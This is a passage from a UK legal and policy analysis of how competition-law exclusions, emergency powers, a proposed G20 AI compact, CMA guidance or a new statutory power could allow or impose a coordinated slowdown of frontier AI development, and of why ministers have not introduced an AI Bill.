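Paragraph 5 of Schedule 3 to the *Competition Act 1998* excludes an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition to the extent that it is "made in order to comply with a legal requirement". It also excludes a company's conduct from the Chapter II prohibition to the extent that the law requires that conduct. Both exclusions are automatic, so no minister has to make an order or find exceptional and compelling reasons.

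If an Act required frontier AI developers to warn each other about dangerous flaws, they would have to agree on how to send and protect the warnings. Paragraph 5 would cover that agreement, but not a promise about prices added to the same document, because that Act would not require the promise.

Developers might not need an agreement if the law imposed a slowdown, because obeying a binding mandate "is plainly not a conspiracy among competitors", as Felstead writes of American law. A statutory cap on training would also reduce the mistrust that makes a voluntary pause difficult, because a company that ignored the cap would risk a penalty.

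The requirement must come from legislation in force in the UK or, in some cases, from the agreement on the UK's withdrawal from the EU. A minister's request would not count, and neither would an American statute. If Congress ordered developers to join an industry body whose members jointly set limits on training, the members' agreement could still break the Chapter I prohibition in the UK.

An exclusion order would be easier to justify in that situation than in any other version of a slowdown, because the two countries' laws would actually conflict and a democratic legislature would have set the limits. The minister could also restrict the order to what the American statute required.

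#### Emergency powers

Ministers could already impose a legal requirement in an extreme emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act lets the government make regulations, which can prohibit specified activities, if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security in the UK. The regulations must be necessary and proportionate, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. They lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them, although the government can make new ones.

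An order under the 2004 Act to shut down a dangerous model in a British data centre would be plausible if the model were already causing serious damage. The Act is poorly suited to a six-month slowdown based on a forecast, and no government appears to have used these powers.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government intends to pass, would bring data centres under cyber security rules. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says it would also require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. According to Business Quarter, the Bill allows further requirements to be added, but the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, accepts that it does not fully deal with AI. Limiting how powerful a model could be would probably stretch cyber security law too far.

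### An international obligation

Paragraph 6 of Schedule 3 has an easier test than paragraph 7, but a minister can use it only if the UK has an international obligation that conflicts with the Act. As with a public policy order, the minister can limit the exclusion to specified circumstances or backdate it.

The government is seeking an international agreement on AI, but it may not be the right kind. On 30 November 2026, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which the UK would negotiate during its presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims:

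- people can tell when AI is going wrong, and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these aims would require rivals to agree on a slowdown. Developers could report incidents and give evaluators access without consulting each other, so the aims would not conflict with the Chapter I prohibition. That would change if the final text called for developers to jointly stop training once a model failed a shared test.

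The compact would also have to be binding. G20 leaders normally make political commitments, which are not obligations in international law. Paragraph 6 lets a minister designate an international "arrangement" on civil aviation and treat it as an obligation. Parliament evidently recognised that some useful arrangements might fall short of an obligation, but it made this exception only for aviation, so a court would probably not extend it to AI.

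Business Quarter reports that Burnham hopes G20 members will agree the compact at their summit in November 2027. That is a long wait for companies that believe the danger could arrive within months. Burnham has acknowledged that governments may need to introduce safeguards before the summit.

The United States may not agree to anything binding. In September, Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly that the UK wanted a single set of global principles for frontier AI. Hours earlier, Donald Trump told the same meeting that the United States would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the UK can take the lead on global guardrails but needs both the United States and China to take part. A treaty without those two countries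 would give a British minister an obligation to cite under paragraph 6, but would leave most of the leading developers free to continue.

The preparations for the G20 have nevertheless produced evidence that could support a public policy order. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, published an exchange, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, in which the Prime Minister read from a letter by the AI Security Institute. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. A minister considering paragraph 7 would want this sort of written advice from a public body. The passages Burnham read describe the danger, but they do not suggest that competition law is preventing developers from reducing it.

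### Guidance from the CMA

Guidance is the quickest route because the CMA can publish it without a minister or Parliament. The CMA can also answer questions about a draft agreement before the companies sign, and update its advice as the technology changes. But customers could still sue the companies, as they could under the promise the CMA made in March 2020.

The CMA has already used guidance to treat climate change as a special case. It normally counts only the benefits to users of the products that an agreement covers, but in its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements it was willing to count the benefits of climate agreements to all UK consumers. It justified this by the scale of the threat and by the UK's binding commitments to reduce emissions.

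The CMA could take a similar approach to agreements that reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Developers could then count the benefit to people who never use their models. Those who most fear such a catastrophe consider the threat comparable in scale to climate change. But the UK has no binding commitment on AI to match its climate targets, so the CMA would find this approach harder to justify until a treaty or an Act created one.

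Even this generous approach would help companies share information more than it would help them slow down, because it would not relax the other section 9 conditions. A court could also reject the CMA's interpretation of "consumers". The CMA could promise not to fine companies that had followed its advice, as it did for environmental agreements, but most boards would want more than that before agreeing to hold back their main product.

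### A power to halt models

Parliament could go further than any of these routes by giving a public body the power to stop a dangerous model. Two parliamentary committees called for new laws on AI in the autumn of 2026, though for different reasons.

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in how the UK manages AI risks. One, discussed in the chapter "Power to stop", is that the government has no power to restrict or halt the deployment of an AI system. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the government also lacks a statutory right of access to models, cannot require evidence of safety before release, and has too little control over training and internal use.

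For a slowdown, the gap in controls on training and internal use matters at least as much as the missing power to halt deployment. A law meant to replace the slowdown agreement would have to cover training and internal use, as the draft order does.

The committee also said that voluntary cooperation is not enough, because the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and nothing guarantees that a developer will act when the institute considers its model more dangerous than the developer does. The draft slowdown order has a similar weakness, because only companies that had signed the agreement would have to stop.

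Developers that accept outside checks may still control what the public learns from those checks. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may be needed to protect security or trade secrets. A statutory regulator could see the full evidence and decide what to publish, whereas an evaluator who depends on the company's permission may have to accept the company's decision.

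The other committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, is made up of MPs and peers and reported on 14 September. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. It focuses on harms that AI is already causing, including discrimination, invasions of privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. It also argues that the law should place more responsibility on the companies that create AI systems, which it says can currently pass liability to the businesses that use them.

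In that report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights considers requiring companies to get approval before high-risk activities. The report would not by itself justify stopping a training run, but the powers it discusses could be used to stop one. If Parliament defined the most advanced training runs as high-risk, a regulator could make each developer wait until it had shown that its safety measures worked. Rivals would not need to agree on a timetable. Critics would have good reason to worry about how much power this gave the regulator.

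#### Why the government has no Bill

Ministers have kept their options open without committing to a law. In a letter to the business committee on 23 September, the AI minister said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration (Narayan, 2026). Five days later, the government told the House of Lords in a written answer that existing regulators would deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Goldsmith and Wood, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Regulating at the point of use can control how a hospital or a bank uses a model, but a slowdown has to take effect before the model reaches them.

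Narayan gave another reason for not legislating. The minister told an event at the Labour Party conference that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK, and therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

John Buyers, a partner at CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. The owners of unlicensed material may sue a developer that trains a model on it, but nothing forbids the developer from training on material it has the right to use. Copyright law also does little to restrict models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. A British cap on training would have the same limitation unless Parliament also banned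 the sale of models that exceeded it.

A ban on sales would give the UK some influence over foreign developers, but they could respond by leaving the British market. The government's most recent objection is based on this risk. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas, including the tools it needs to defend itself against AI.

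Reynolds was responding to a speech given the day before by Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6). Metreweli wanted developers to give independent researchers access to their models before release, and compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. She said that worldwide spending on AI exceeds £2 trillion a year, while the AI Security Institute receives £80 million.

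The objection is stronger against a limit on development speed than against a testing requirement. A company that already lets outsiders test its models would lose little by doing so for the British market, but it would be unlikely to hold back its best model worldwide for one medium-sized market. A British law could therefore probably help the government learn more about new models, but it could not control how quickly American and Chinese companies build them.

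An exclusion order avoids part of Reynolds's objection, because developers that choose to slow down have no reason to leave the UK. It would still delay the tools that Reynolds wants Britain to have. Developers seeking an order would probably have to persuade Reynolds, as business secretary, that the delay was worthwhile.

The lack of a Bill also makes an order harder to defend as a stopgap. Ministers have set no timetable for a permanent law, so an order made now would leave the companies' own agreement as the main control on the pace of development, with nothing planned to replace it.
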